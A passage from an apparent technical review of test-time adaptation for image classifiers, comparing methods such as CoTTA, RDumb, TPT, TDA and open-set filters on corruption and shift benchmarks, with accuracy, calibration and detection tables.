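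Updating the teacher more slowly only postpones the problem. With β = 0.9999, CoTTA did better than with a frozen teacher over 20 passes through CIFAR-10-C, but its accuracy fell below the frozen version's in a stream of 100 passes. An engineer who doesn't know how long the system will run can't choose β from a short test.

The next table gives results for complete methods, with batches of 64 images and 20 passes through ImageNet-C and DomainNet-126. AdaContrast is a teacher-student method that combines contrastive learning with labels refined by comparing similar images.

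| System | ImageNet-C, 20 passes | DomainNet-126, 20 passes | CCC-Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 18.0% | 54.7% | 16.8% |
| New statistics | 31.4% | 54.4% | 27.3% |
| RDumb | 41.7% | 59.0% | 37.0% |
| CoTTA, averaged teacher | 52.8% | 45.6% | 8.3% |
| CoTTA, frozen teacher | 35.4% | 56.0% | 26.3% |
| AdaContrast, averaged teacher | 18.8% | 61.7% | 2.4% |
| AdaContrast, frozen teacher | 40.4% | 64.4% | 23.6% |
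| RoTTA, averaged teacher | 13.2% | 50.3% | 1.1% |
| RoTTA, frozen teacher | 32.9% | 56.6% | 21.7% |

CoTTA's best and worst results in this table both come from corrupted ImageNet photographs. It beat every other system on repeated ImageNet-C, where the same 15 corruptions keep returning, but collapsed on CCC, where the mixture of corruptions keeps changing. Even on repeated ImageNet-C, its negative flip rate (its share of new errors) rose with every pass, so it was losing some of what the source model had learned.

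Frozen teachers prevented collapse in all the results shown, and they did well on DomainNet-126's natural shifts. But on CCC, all three did worse than new statistics alone. An engineer who expects constantly changing corruptions would get higher accuracy from new statistics alone, with no risk of accumulated errors.

The paper also gives two drawbacks of fixed reset intervals. The interval is one more setting that may not suit every stream, and accuracy falls sharply after each reset, when a car may need to recognize a sign. Even so, RDumb had the highest average accuracy over the paper's five benchmarks with batches of 64 (53.3%, against 50.4% for the best frozen-teacher method). With batches of 10, the frozen-teacher version of AdaContrast did better than RDumb (48.8% against 46.2%).

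CoTTA's partial restoration has a similar tuning problem. Its best rate was 10% of weights per step on CIFAR-10-C but 0.01% on ImageNet-C. When the researchers chose the rate on ImageNet-C and used it everywhere, CoTTA's average accuracy rose only from 51.2% to 51.6%.

### Balanced memories for correlated streams

The remedies so far limit the damage updates can do over time. NOTE (2022) and RoTTA (2023) instead change which inputs make up each update batch. A batch filled with one sign distorts the normalization statistics, as described earlier, and pushes the shared weights toward a single label.

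Both methods store recent images in a small memory and balance it across the predicted classes. If the memory has room for 64 images and the classifier has predicted eight types of sign, the memory keeps about eight images of each type, even when 95% of recent signs show speed limits. RoTTA trains on this memory at regular intervals, weights each image according to how long it has been stored, and updates its normalization statistics gradually.

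The system can balance the memory only by the classes it predicts. If it labels foggy stop signs "yield", they will fill the places reserved for yield signs, and the memory will look balanced when it isn't. Images from rare classes also stay in memory longer, so it may still contain clear-weather stop signs when every recent speed-limit sign is foggy. Weighting images by age reduces the influence of old ones but leaves less evidence about rare classes.

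A balanced memory doesn't prevent collapse over long streams. RoTTA scored 82.3% on repeated CIFAR-10-C, slightly above RDumb's 81.1%, but only 1.1% on CCC. PeTTA (2024) combines a balanced memory with several safeguards for long streams, including a teacher that changes at a variable rate, but it also scored below the fixed classifier on CCC, at 13.4%. These streams weren't sorted by class, so they didn't test the main purpose of a balanced memory. In a separate test on CIFAR-10-C with increasingly correlated classes, the frozen-teacher versions lost less accuracy than the originals.

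### Resets triggered by drift

A fixed schedule may reset a model that is working well or leave a damaged one running for hundreds of batches. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, instead resets the model when its predictions change suddenly. The method keeps running estimates of the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the entropy H, and calculates

z = |H − μ| / σ

One version resets the model when z exceeds 2.5. A second version uses KL divergence to measure how far the predicted probabilities have moved from a reference distribution. Mishra also tested soft resets, which move the weights only part of the way back to their source values.

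On CCC-Medium, RDumb averaged 41.6%, while full resets averaged 44.2% when triggered by entropy and 43.8% when triggered by KL divergence. Soft resets averaged 41.7% with either trigger. Most of the advantage of entropy-triggered full resets over RDumb came from the fastest stream, where they scored 43.1% against RDumb's 37.4%. On the slowest stream, they led by only half a point.

This is weak evidence that drift detection helps. Mishra used streams of one million images instead of 7.5 million and compared thresholds on the same benchmark used for the results. Mishra also claims gains of 3 to 5 points in some places, but the averages in the paper are 2.6 and 2.1.

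Random variation could trigger some of the resets. If entropy varied normally around a steady mean, z would exceed 2.5 about once in 80 batches. The paper doesn't report how often resets occurred, so part of the gain could come from a different number of resets. A fair control would use the same number of resets at random times.

The trigger can also miss gradual collapse. As the model becomes more confident, its entropy falls a little with each batch, and the running mean falls with it. The difference H − μ can therefore stay small even as the model collapses to giving the same answer for every input. SAR's rule, which resets the model when average entropy falls below a fixed level, would catch this case, but it would miss a model that makes errors at ordinary levels of confidence. An engineer could use both triggers and set a maximum interval between resets in case neither fires.

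### Monitoring risk without labels

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) develops an alarm with a statistical guarantee. The alarm compares the adapting system's average error since deployment with the source model's error on its original kind of data. It goes off when a lower bound on the adapting system's error exceeds an upper bound on the source model's error by more than a chosen tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.

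Without labels, the monitor has to infer errors from uncertainty. It flags a prediction when one minus the highest class probability exceeds a threshold. The true error rate is then

share flagged − share flagged but right + share unflagged but wrong

The monitor can see only the first of these shares. It estimates the second from labeled source images and drops the third, which gives a lower bound. In simplified form,

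error rate ≥ share flagged now − share flagged but right on source images

Suppose the monitor flags 30% of signs in fog, and 5% of all predictions on clear-weather images were correct but flagged. Then at least 25% of the predictions in fog should be wrong.

The bound depends on the assumption that, between the source images and the new conditions, the share of predictions that are correct but flagged rises by no more than the share in the new conditions that are wrong but unflagged. If fog makes the classifier less confident about many signs that it still labels correctly, the monitor may overestimate the error and raise a false alarm. The assumption held for nearly all the adapted models that Schirmer and colleagues tested, but checking it in use requires labels.

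If the assumption holds and the inputs are independent, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, which was 20% in the experiments. Successive video frames aren't independent, so the guarantee wouldn't cover them directly. The guarantee also doesn't limit missed alarms. If a model makes many confident mistakes, the monitor doesn't flag them and can underestimate the error indefinitely.

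Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor with Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT, using 1,000 labeled source images to set thresholds. On ImageNet-C images with severe noise, it raised an alarm within 25 steps for every method. It also detected a harmful shift in yearbook portraits from later years. It raised no alarm on ordinary ImageNet images or on satellite photographs, where the error rose gradually but remained within the tolerance.

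They also made Tent collapse by setting a very high learning rate. The model soon gave every image the same label, and the monitor raised an alarm soon after, even though Tent lowers uncertainty. The monitor probably caught the collapse because the researchers reset the threshold for each adapted model using the labeled source images. A collapsed model gets nearly all of those images wrong, so the new threshold flags nearly everything.

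The monitor initially failed for methods that adapt only the final layer, such as T3A. These methods rescale the final layer's weights, which makes uncertainty similar for every image, so uncertainty no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. Replacing uncertainty with the distance from an image's features to the nearest class prototype fixed the problem.

Because the monitor averages over the whole stream, it can also respond slowly to a late collapse. Suppose the source error is 10%, the tolerance is 5 points, and the system's error stays at 10% for 10,000 batches, then jumps to 90%. Even if every error were measured exactly, the average would exceed 15% only after 667 more batches. After 100,000 good batches, the delay would be about 6,700. Restarting the monitor regularly shortens the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

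An alarm also doesn't show that adaptation caused the drop in accuracy. If the source model's accuracy falls from 95% in clear weather to 60% in fog, and adaptation raises it to 80%, the monitor should still raise an alarm, because 80% is well below the original level. Switching adaptation off would lower accuracy back to 60%. Someone should inspect the system after an alarm, but they still need evidence of how accurate the adapted and source models are in fog to choose between them.

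### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Comparing the predictions of several models provides another estimate that needs no labels. If two models disagree on an image, at least one of them is wrong. Let e₁ and e₂ be their error rates and D the share of images on which they disagree. Then

e₁ + e₂ ≥ D

If the source and adapted models disagree on 40% of inputs, their average error is at least 20%. This bound holds for any kind of shift but doesn't show which model is worse.

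Agreement doesn't prove that either model is right, since two copies that have both collapsed to predicting "stop" agree on every sign. Researchers therefore need further assumptions to estimate accuracy from agreement. AETTA (2024) compares an adapted model's predictions with its predictions when some activations are switched off at random, and adjusts the estimate for cases where adaptation has failed. The method assumes that the model's wrong answers are unstable, which may not be true of a confident mistake.

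*Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) uses several models to predict accuracy under a shift without labels on the new data. For many shifts, after a suitable transformation, agreement between pairs of models on the new data falls close to a straight line when plotted against their agreement on the original data. The models' accuracies often follow the same line. An engineer can fit the line to the agreement rates, then use it to predict each model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the original data. The prediction fails if the agreement and accuracy lines differ, for instance because the models share errors in the new conditions.

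These methods estimate accuracy but, unlike the sequential monitor, don't limit the probability of a false alarm. They are useful for comparing settings or deciding when to request labels, but before use they should be checked on streams where the system is known to collapse.

### Rules for when to update

*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024) uses a sequential test to detect changes in the distribution of entropy. A system can use such a test to leave its weights alone when conditions are familiar, which could avoid the small losses that Tent causes on mild corruptions. But Schirmer and colleagues point out that a change in entropy may or may not lower accuracy. The test can also miss a drop in accuracy if entropy stays the same.

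Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, published in October 2026, use a few labels to decide directly. Their controller, PORTAL, chooses among the unchanged model and several alternatives for each batch, such as one with new statistics and one that averages predictions over an image and its mirror image. It works as follows:

1. Every candidate makes its predictions before any labels arrive.
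2. PORTAL groups images by the combination of labels that the candidates gave them.
3. It asks for the label of an image on which the leading candidate and a rival disagree. One label shows whether each candidate was right.
4. It stops when the remaining label budget couldn't change the winner, or when another label would cost more than the possible gain in accuracy.
5. It applies the winner to the other images in the batch.

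The benefit was clearest on PACS when the images arrived sorted by class. The unchanged model scored 50.88%. Combining new statistics with mirror images lowered the score to 22.58%, because each batch contained mostly one class. PORTAL avoided this drop and scored 51.28%, only 0.4 points above the unchanged model.

When one candidate is nearly always best, choosing among them can slightly reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, always using new statistics with mirror images gave 79.65% accuracy, and PORTAL gave 79.26%. PORTAL used an average of 612 labels, while a simpler controller with similar accuracy used 7,065.

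Choosing between two close candidates can take many labels. In a test on brightness and JPEG corruptions, the probability of picking the worse one was still 24% to 39% after 75 labels. If the labeled images are unrepresentative and favor the worse candidate, more labels of the same kind make the controller more likely to choose it. Suppose one candidate is 5 points better overall but looks 5 points worse on average on the labeled images. With a standard deviation of 0.5 per comparison, the probability of choosing the wrong candidate rises from 69% with 25 labels to 84% with 100.

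Old labels can also become misleading. Zhang and colleagues simulated a sudden reversal in which the candidates' predictions stayed the same but the correct labels changed. The controller treated its accumulated evidence as sufficient and requested no new labels, so its accuracy late in the stream fell from 72.21% to 22.54%. Multiplying the weight of old evidence by 0.9 at each step brought accuracy back up to 67.66%. A system therefore needs to keep requesting occasional labels even when the best choice seems clear.

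A system can use an update to make predictions on the current batch and then discard it. In another experiment, two copies of a model processed the same future inputs, but only one kept the latest update. The update improved accuracy by 0.23 points on the current batch but lowered it by 0.20 points on the next.

For a system with no labels, the evidence favors caution. The system should start with new statistics from varied batches, take gradient steps only if they improved accuracy in realistic tests, and reset its weights on a schedule chosen from those tests. The interval between resets should be longer than the system's recovery time after a change, or the resets will keep discarding updates before they become useful. Monitors can trigger extra resets, but the absence of an alarm is not a good reason to postpone a scheduled one.

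### What validation covers after the weights change

Engineers normally validate a classifier by measuring its accuracy on labeled images before deployment. If the classifier stays fixed, the result applies to the deployed model, though only in conditions like those in the test. Once an adapting system changes its weights, the result applies to a model that is no longer in use.

Other measurements of the source model may also no longer hold after an update, such as that it recognizes 98% of stop signs or that its labels are reliable when its confidence is above 90%. Entropy minimization is especially likely to invalidate a confidence threshold, because it makes predictions more confident whether or not they are right. The system may also label the same photograph differently on different days, so its test results may not be repeatable.

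Engineers have to validate the source model, update rule and reset rule together, on the kinds of stream the system will meet. Each test stream counts as one observation, even if it contains millions of images, because it produces only one sequence of updates. If 59 independent test streams produce no collapse, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of similar streams would cause one. With 27 streams, the number of runs in CCC, that limit is about 11%.

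Resets make this testing more practical. Without them, the system will eventually run for longer than any test. If it restores all its weights and other stored state every 1,000 batches, engineers can test many streams of 1,000 batches instead of trying to reproduce months of continuous use.

Testing the adapted model on labeled source images at intervals during operation shows whether it has lost accuracy under the original conditions. This test can't detect that a model which still works in clear weather has learned to misread signs in fog. Engineers investigating such a failure need the exact weights that produced the wrong label, so the system should save its weights regularly, along with enough of the stream to replay the updates between saves.

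## Adapting large vision-language models

Most source models in the previous sections learned from about a million labeled photographs or fewer. A model trained on much broader data meets fewer inputs unlike its training data, so adaptation may have less to correct. The evidence so far is mixed. Updating the normalization statistics no longer helped networks trained on billions of Instagram images, but MEMO still reduced one such network's error by nearly 12 points. Vision-language models allow a more thorough test of this idea.

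### How CLIP classifies

CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, called features. Training on a huge collection of captioned web images made each image's features similar to those of its caption.

To build a road-sign classifier, an engineer writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a stop sign". If v stands for the image's features and t_k for the features of the prompt for class k, the class probabilities are

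p_k = exp(100 cos(v, t_k)) / Σ_j exp(100 cos(v, t_j))

With cosine similarities of 0.27 for "stop", 0.25 for "yield" and 0.22 for "speed limit", the probabilities are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01. The engineer needs no labeled photographs and can compute the text features once, before deployment.

CLIP's broad training makes it a strong classifier, even without adaptation, when the style of an image changes. Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, tested a CLIP model whose image encoder is a ResNet-50. It labeled 58.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels. On artistic versions of ImageNet's classes, CLIP labeled 56.2% correctly and the ImageNet-trained network 36.2%.

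Image corruptions still reduce CLIP's accuracy sharply. With the vision transformer ViT-B/16 as its image encoder, CLIP scored 66.7% on ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 24.5% on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C at severity 5, according to *Panda* (Deng, Bao and colleagues, 2026).

Using 80 prompt templates instead of one also improves a fixed CLIP model. It raised ViT-B/16's average accuracy from 57.2% to 59.4% on four shifted versions of ImageNet: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, the artistic versions and a set of sketches. The 80 prompts add almost no computation per image because the engineer can combine their text features in advance. An adaptation method should therefore have to beat this ensemble as well as the single prompt.

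### Test-time prompt tuning

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), which Shu and colleagues introduced, changes the prompt and leaves both encoders alone. The words "a photo of a" enter the text encoder as four lists of numbers, and TPT treats these numbers as adjustable weights. For each image it does the following:

1. Make 63 randomly cropped copies, giving 64 views with the original.
2. Classify every view, and keep the 10% with the lowest entropy.
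3. Average the class probabilities of the views that remain, and compute the entropy of that average.
4. Take one gradient step on the prompt to lower this entropy.
5. Classify the original image with the new prompt, then restore the old one.

TPT resembles MEMO but updates only the prompt, which worked better in Shu and colleagues' tests than updating either encoder or the whole model. Unlike MEMO, it also discards uncertain views, because a random crop may have cut out the object. With ResNet-50, discarding these views accounted for half of the 3.2-point gain on the shifted datasets.

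With ViT-B/16, TPT averaged 60.8% accuracy on the four shifted datasets, 3.6 points better than a single prompt but only 1.4 points better than the 80-prompt ensemble. The ensemble was slightly more accurate on artistic images and sketches, while TPT did much better on ImageNet-A (54.8% against 49.9%).

TPT's benefit may not come from its gradient step. A later method, ZERO, takes a vote among the confident views without changing the model. In *The Illusion of Progress?*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured 62.5% for ZERO and 60.8% for TPT on the same four datasets.

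### A cache of confident examples

TPT forgets each image after classifying it. The training-free dynamic adapter (TDA), from Karmanov, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, instead remembers examples and changes no weights:

1. Encode the image, and let CLIP predict its label.
2. Store the image's features in a positive cache under the predicted label. Each class has three places. Once they are full, a new image replaces the stored one with the highest entropy, provided its own entropy is lower.
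3. If the prediction is moderately uncertain, offer the features to a negative cache, which has two places per class. Mark every class to which CLIP gave a probability above 3%.
4. Adjust CLIP's scores according to how closely the image resembles the stored ones.

With s_k for CLIP's original score for class k, the adjusted score is

s′_k = s_k + Σ_i A(v·q_i) − Σ_j A(v·n_j), where A(z) = α exp(−β(1 − z))

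The first sum covers images in the positive cache with label k, and the second covers images in the negative cache for which class k is marked. α controls how much a stored image counts, and β controls how quickly its influence fades as similarity falls.

Suppose α = 2 and β = 5, and CLIP scores a foggy sign at 24.0 for "yield" and 23.5 for "stop". Three stored stop signs each have a similarity of 0.9 to the new image, and three stored yield signs each have a similarity of 0.8. Ignoring the negative cache, "stop" gains 3.6 and "yield" gains 2.2, so the label changes from "yield" to "stop".

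It is unclear why the negative cache helps. Karmanov and colleagues say it records the classes an image does not belong to, but their formula marks the classes that CLIP considered possible, including the most likely one. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) also writes the negative cache as a subtracted term. In tests on ImageNet with ResNet-50, each cache alone raised accuracy from 59.8% to 60.8%, and the two together raised it to 61.4%.

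Karmanov and colleagues chose TDA's settings and reported its results on the same ImageNet validation images, so the ImageNet gain may be slightly overstated. They kept those settings fixed for ten other datasets, where TDA averaged 67.5% with ViT-B/16, compared with 64.6% for the 80-prompt ensemble.

TDA's clearest advantage is speed. The ResNet-50 model labeled 50,000 images in 12 minutes without adaptation, 16 minutes with TDA, and 12 hours and 50 minutes with TPT.

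A cache depends on the accuracy of its labels, a weakness that *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also points out. On a motorway without stop signs, every image stored under "stop" is mislabeled and raises the "stop" score of similar signs. In *ETTA*, Dastmalchi, An and Cheraghian (2025) criticize small caches for ignoring most of the stream. Their method updates its class representations with every incoming image. This gives it more evidence, but some of that evidence comes from images that CLIP labeled with little confidence.

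### The TTA-VLM benchmark

Papers on these methods often reuse competing methods' scores from earlier papers, which may have used different prompts or model weights. Sheng and colleagues built the TTA-VLM benchmark to remove these differences. It covers eight episodic methods, which adapt to one image at a time, and seven online methods, which also use earlier images. The 15 datasets are ImageNet, its four shifted versions and ten specialized collections, including ones of aircraft, flowers and satellite photographs. All methods start from the same model and the single prompt "a photo of a", and online methods receive one image at a time in a fixed order.

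The table shows some results for CLIP with ViT-B/16. DMN, like TDA, keeps a memory of past images. ECALP links images and prompts in a graph and spreads labels between similar ones.

| System | Ten specialized datasets | Four shifted ImageNets | Time per 1,000 images | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed CLIP | 63.7% | 57.2% | 71 s | 1.4 GB |
| TPT | 64.9% | 60.8% | 442 s | 14.7 GB |
| ZERO | 63.9% | 62.5% | 384 s | 1.6 GB |
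| TDA | 66.3% | 58.6% | 74 s | 1.4 GB |
| DMN, one view | 66.2% | 57.8% | 249 s | 16.4 GB |
| DMN, many views | 66.8% | 62.5% | 361 s | 16.5 GB |
| ECALP | 68.0% | 58.9% | 78 s | 1.4 GB |

Sheng and colleagues conclude that later methods offer little improvement over TPT. This is fair for the episodic methods. On the specialized datasets, none of them beat TPT by more than 0.01 points with ViT-B/16, and TPT was the best of them with ResNet-50. But the online method ECALP beat fixed CLIP by 4.2 points with little extra computation, so the conclusion understates what online methods can gain. Part of ECALP's gain came from a large improvement on satellite photographs, but its average gain on the other nine datasets was still 3.2 points.

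Comparing the two versions of DMN separates the effect of memory from that of extra views. On the specialized datasets, memory supplied most of the improvement, and extra views added only 0.6 points. On the shifted ImageNets, memory with one view added 0.6 points, and extra views added another 4.7. The benchmark gave TDA only one view per image, which may help explain why TDA gained 1.4 points on the shifted ImageNets there, compared with 4.5 in its original paper.

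The methods transferred poorly to SigLIP, a similar model trained with a different loss. Seven of the eight episodic methods lowered its accuracy on the specialized datasets, and the eighth, TPT, raised it by only 0.2 points. But on the shifted ImageNets, ZERO raised SigLIP's accuracy from 67.3% to 72.4%, mostly because of a large gain on ImageNet-A.

Adaptation also combined poorly with tuning before deployment. MaPLe, which adjusts the inputs of both encoders using 16 labeled ImageNet images per class, raised CLIP's accuracy on the specialized datasets from 63.7% to 64.6%. Four episodic methods then lowered that accuracy. ECALP raised the tuned model's accuracy to 67.8%, but it had reached 68.0% without MaPLe.

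This finding may depend on the classes, since Sheng and colleagues tested the tuned models on classes that mostly differed from those used in tuning. Shu and colleagues had earlier combined TPT with CoOp, which learns a prompt from the same kind of labeled ImageNet data. On shifted versions of ImageNet, where the classes stayed the same, CoOp alone scored 59.3%, TPT alone 60.8% and the combination 62.8%.

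### Losses in calibration and detection

A car might slow down whenever its classifier's confidence falls below 90%. That rule works only if the confidence is trustworthy, which the expected calibration error (ECE) measures. It sorts predictions into groups by confidence and compares each group's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b, out of n in total. If a model is 90% confident about every image but right about only 70%, its ECE is 20%. Every method for which Sheng and colleagues report ECE increased CLIP's average. With ResNet-50, some of the results were:

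| System | Accuracy, specialized datasets | ECE, specialized datasets | ECE, ImageNet and its shifted versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed CLIP | 55.8% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| C-TPT | 57.4% | 6.6% | 12.0% |
| TPT | 57.8% | 11.3% | 16.4% |
| TDA | 58.1% | 9.2% | 11.5% |
| ECALP | 59.4% | 32.2% | 53.0% |

TPT gained two points of accuracy on the specialized datasets but doubled the calibration error. ECALP was the most accurate method on them but by far the worst calibrated. C-TPT adds a term that spreads the text features of different classes apart, which prevented most of the increase in calibration error on the specialized datasets but less of it on ImageNet.

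Some of this harm may be repairable. Dividing all the scores by a constant changes the confidence without changing any predicted label, and an engineer could choose the constant using labeled images. The constant might not suit new conditions, though, so the confidence threshold would need testing under those conditions too.

Episodic methods also made it harder to detect images from unknown classes. Sheng and colleagues removed half of the class names and measured how often an image from a remaining class received higher confidence than one from a removed class. Guessing would score 50%. Fixed CLIP scored 66.2%, TPT 64.6% and the worst method 62.1%.

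Resistance to adversarial images did not fall in the same way. On ImageNet images altered to fool fixed CLIP with ViT-B/16, CLIP and TPT both scored 0%, while ZERO scored 38.9%. The attack did not target ZERO, so this result shows only that voting helps against an attacker who expects the fixed model. Adversarial images in an online method's stream could also make its predictions for ordinary images less accurate. TDA's accuracy on ordinary images fell from 58.1% to 56.5%, still slightly above fixed CLIP's 55.9%.

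### Gains on corrupted images

TTA-VLM contains no corrupted datasets, so it omits the kind of shift on which fixed CLIP does worst. Deng and colleagues tested nine adaptation methods on corrupted images at severity 5, with and without their own method, Panda.

Panda tries to isolate the effect of the corruption. It cuts a batch of images into square patches, shuffles them, and assembles a few new images from the pieces. These retain the noise or blur but show no recognizable object. Panda averages their features to get n̄ and subtracts a multiple of it from the features of every real image:

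d = v − βn̄

Each class score then changes by −β n̄·t_k, which is the same for every image in the batch. In effect, Panda lowers the scores of classes whose prompts resemble the corruption. This corrects a model that labels too many noisy images "frog", for example.

Deng and colleagues justify the subtraction with a one-dimensional model. A feature is the sum of a class signal with variance 1 and independent corruption with variance s², and the classifier uses the sign of the sum. If the shuffled images give an estimate of the corruption that has the same variance and a correlation of r with it, accuracy is

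1/2 + (1/π) arctan(1 / (s√(1 − r² + (β − r)²)))

With s = 1 and no subtraction, accuracy is 75%. When r = 0.8, subtracting with β = 0.8 raises accuracy to 83%, but β = 2 lowers it to 70%. Subtraction lowers accuracy whenever β exceeds 2r.

The CIFAR tests used ViT-B/32, a smaller-cost version of CLIP, and the ImageNet-C test used ViT-B/16. BATCLIP adapts both encoders.

| System | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
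|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed CLIP | 59.0% | 31.8% | 24.5% |
| TPT | 62.2% | 32.1% | 25.2% |
| ZERO | 63.2% | 29.5% | 24.6% |
| BATCLIP | 65.7% | 36.5% | 25.6% |
| Tent | 62.8% | 35.7% | 25.3% |
| SAR | 63.3% | 39.1% | 31.8% |
| Panda alone | 61.6% | 33.4% | 26.2% |
| Tent with Panda | 71.1% | 38.4% | 28.2% |
| SAR with Panda | 70.7% | 41.7% | 32.4% |

Adaptation can still help a broadly trained model considerably. SAR, designed for ordinary classifiers, did much better on ImageNet-C than TPT, ZERO or BATCLIP. Panda improved every method on all three datasets and added less than 10% to the running time.

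These tests address some of the objections raised in the benchmark paper. Deng and colleagues ran the methods under a common protocol with one prompt, and tuned each existing method on its own before adding Panda. But their main results cover only CLIP, and measure only accuracy, bias toward certain classes, and speed. They don't show whether Panda preserves calibration or the ability to detect unknown classes, or whether it works on SigLIP.

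The main results of both studies also omit streams in which the mix of classes changes. Panda could do poorly on such streams. If nearly every image in a batch shows a speed-limit sign, the shuffled pieces may still share the sign's colors and digits, and subtracting them could remove evidence for the correct class.

### Adapted small models and stronger fixed ones

Choosing a better fixed model can help more than adapting CLIP. SigLIP's image encoder has the same ViT-B/16 design as CLIP's, so it should take about as long to run. Without adaptation, SigLIP scored 73.9% on the specialized datasets and 67.3% on the shifted ImageNets, compared with 68.0% and 62.5% for the best adapted versions of CLIP in the benchmark. Adapted CLIP did better in some cases, such as satellite photographs, where ECALP raised it to 55.7% and fixed SigLIP scored only 41.3%.

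The choice of source model also matters on corrupted images. Adapted CLIP's best result on ImageNet-C in the table above is 32.4%, barely higher than the 31.6% of the unadapted vision transformer in the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, and only half of what that transformer reached with EATA. CLIP's breadth is therefore little help to an engineer whose classes are fixed and whose main problem is noise or blur.

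CLIP's ViT-B/32 model divides an image into 49 patches and ViT-B/16 into 196, so ViT-B/16 needs roughly four times as much computation per image. On the specialized datasets, ViT-B/32 with ECALP scored 63.5%, and ViT-B/16 without adaptation scored 63.7%. ECALP added about 10% to the running time of ViT-B/16. If its overhead is also small on ViT-B/32, adapting ViT-B/32 gives nearly the same accuracy as ViT-B/16 without adaptation, with much less computation.

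The reverse holds on the shifted ImageNets, where the best adapted ViT-B/32, which used DMN with 64 views, scored 53.9% and fixed ViT-B/16 scored 57.2% with one view. Encoding 64 views with ViT-B/32 also takes about 16 times as much computation as encoding one with ViT-B/16.

Sheng and colleagues timed the methods only on ViT-B/16, so these comparisons of compute are estimates. Neither they nor Deng and colleagues compared an adapted model with a larger fixed one under the same limits on time and memory. CLIP dates from 2021 and SigLIP from 2023, so the advantage of adaptation could be smaller or larger with newer models.

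## Unknown classes and new tasks

Most of the gains described so far came from images of classes in the model's training data. The classifier can't output a correct label for a sign from an unknown class, so the best response is to reject the sign. A new task does have correct answers, but the model can't produce them until someone provides the rule.

### Why higher confidence is the wrong goal

Suppose a car encounters a tram-crossing sign, a type that wasn't in its training set. The classifier scores it 1 for "stop", 0.5 for "yield" and 0 for "speed limit", which gives probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The car ignores any label with a probability below 0.7, so it correctly ignores all three.

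If entropy minimization triples all the scores, the probabilities become 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04, and the car brakes for a stop sign that isn't there. Entropy has fallen from 1.02 to 0.62, so the update counts as a success under the proxy loss.

The same update would help with a foggy stop sign that scored 2, 1 and 0. Its probability of "stop" would rise from 0.67, which the car ignores, to 0.95. A new threshold of 0.9 would separate the two signs again, but no threshold will work once the classifier is as confident about the unknown sign as about the known one. Unknown signs also contribute to the gradients and the batch statistics, so they can make the classifier less accurate on known signs.

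If the system could detect that a sign was unknown, it could raise the entropy of its prediction instead. At the maximum of 1.10, each label has a probability of 0.33 and the car acts on none of them.

### How open-set methods filter inputs

Open-set methods are designed for streams that contain unknown classes. They try to identify inputs from those classes, then exclude them from updates or treat them differently.

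SoTTA (2023) uses the simplest filter. It learns from images stored in a memory, and it stores an image only if the highest class probability exceeds a threshold. This excludes the tram sign, whose highest probability is 0.51, but not an unknown sign that the classifier confidently mislabels.

OSTTA learns from an image only if the adapted model is more confident about its label than the original model was. If confidence in "stop" drops from 0.60 to 0.55 during adaptation, OSTTA leaves the image out. *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (2023) explains that this might work because all images update the same weights, and correctly labeled images tend to push them in similar directions. Their combined effect can outweigh that of a mislabeled image, so confidence in the wrong label may fall even though the system is minimizing entropy.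 The argument is weaker when unknown images are numerous and similar, because they could then dominate the updates.

UniEnt (2024) compares each image's features with a prototype, or typical set of features, for every known class. It divides the similarity scores into two clusters and treats the less similar images as unknown. It then minimizes the entropy of the classifier's predictions for the known group and maximizes it for the unknown group. Putting an image in either group by mistake can therefore do harm. For example, putting a foggy stop sign in the unknown group makes the classifier less sure about stop signs.

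### Accuracy and detection in the 2026 benchmark

Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, tested how well these methods work. In their main experiments, half of each batch came from known classes and half from unknown ones, all with artificial corruptions at severity 5. In the smaller benchmark, the known images came from CIFAR-10-C, and the unknown ones were either house numbers or pictures from CIFAR-100, which look more like the known images. They restored the source model before each new corruption.

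The table's accuracy figures cover only known images and assume that the system labels all of them. As in the CLIP tests, detection is how often a known image receives higher confidence than an unknown one.

| System | Accuracy, with house numbers | Detection of house numbers | Accuracy, with CIFAR-100 | Detection of CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 81.7% | 77.9% | 81.7% | 77.6% |
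| Tent | 85.3% | 70.0% | 87.2% | 77.0% |
| SoTTA | 86.3% | 68.1% | 86.7% | 77.7% |
| OSTTA | 85.1% | 74.5% | 86.7% | 77.6% |
| SAR | 85.5% | 80.9% | 86.8% | 80.3% |
| UniEnt | 84.6% | 87.2% | 85.6% | 81.5% |

With house numbers in the stream, Tent gained 3.5 points in accuracy but lost nearly 8 points in detection. SoTTA was the most accurate method but the worst at detection, although it was designed for streams like this. UniEnt beat the fixed classifier on both measures and was only 1.6 points less accurate than SoTTA.

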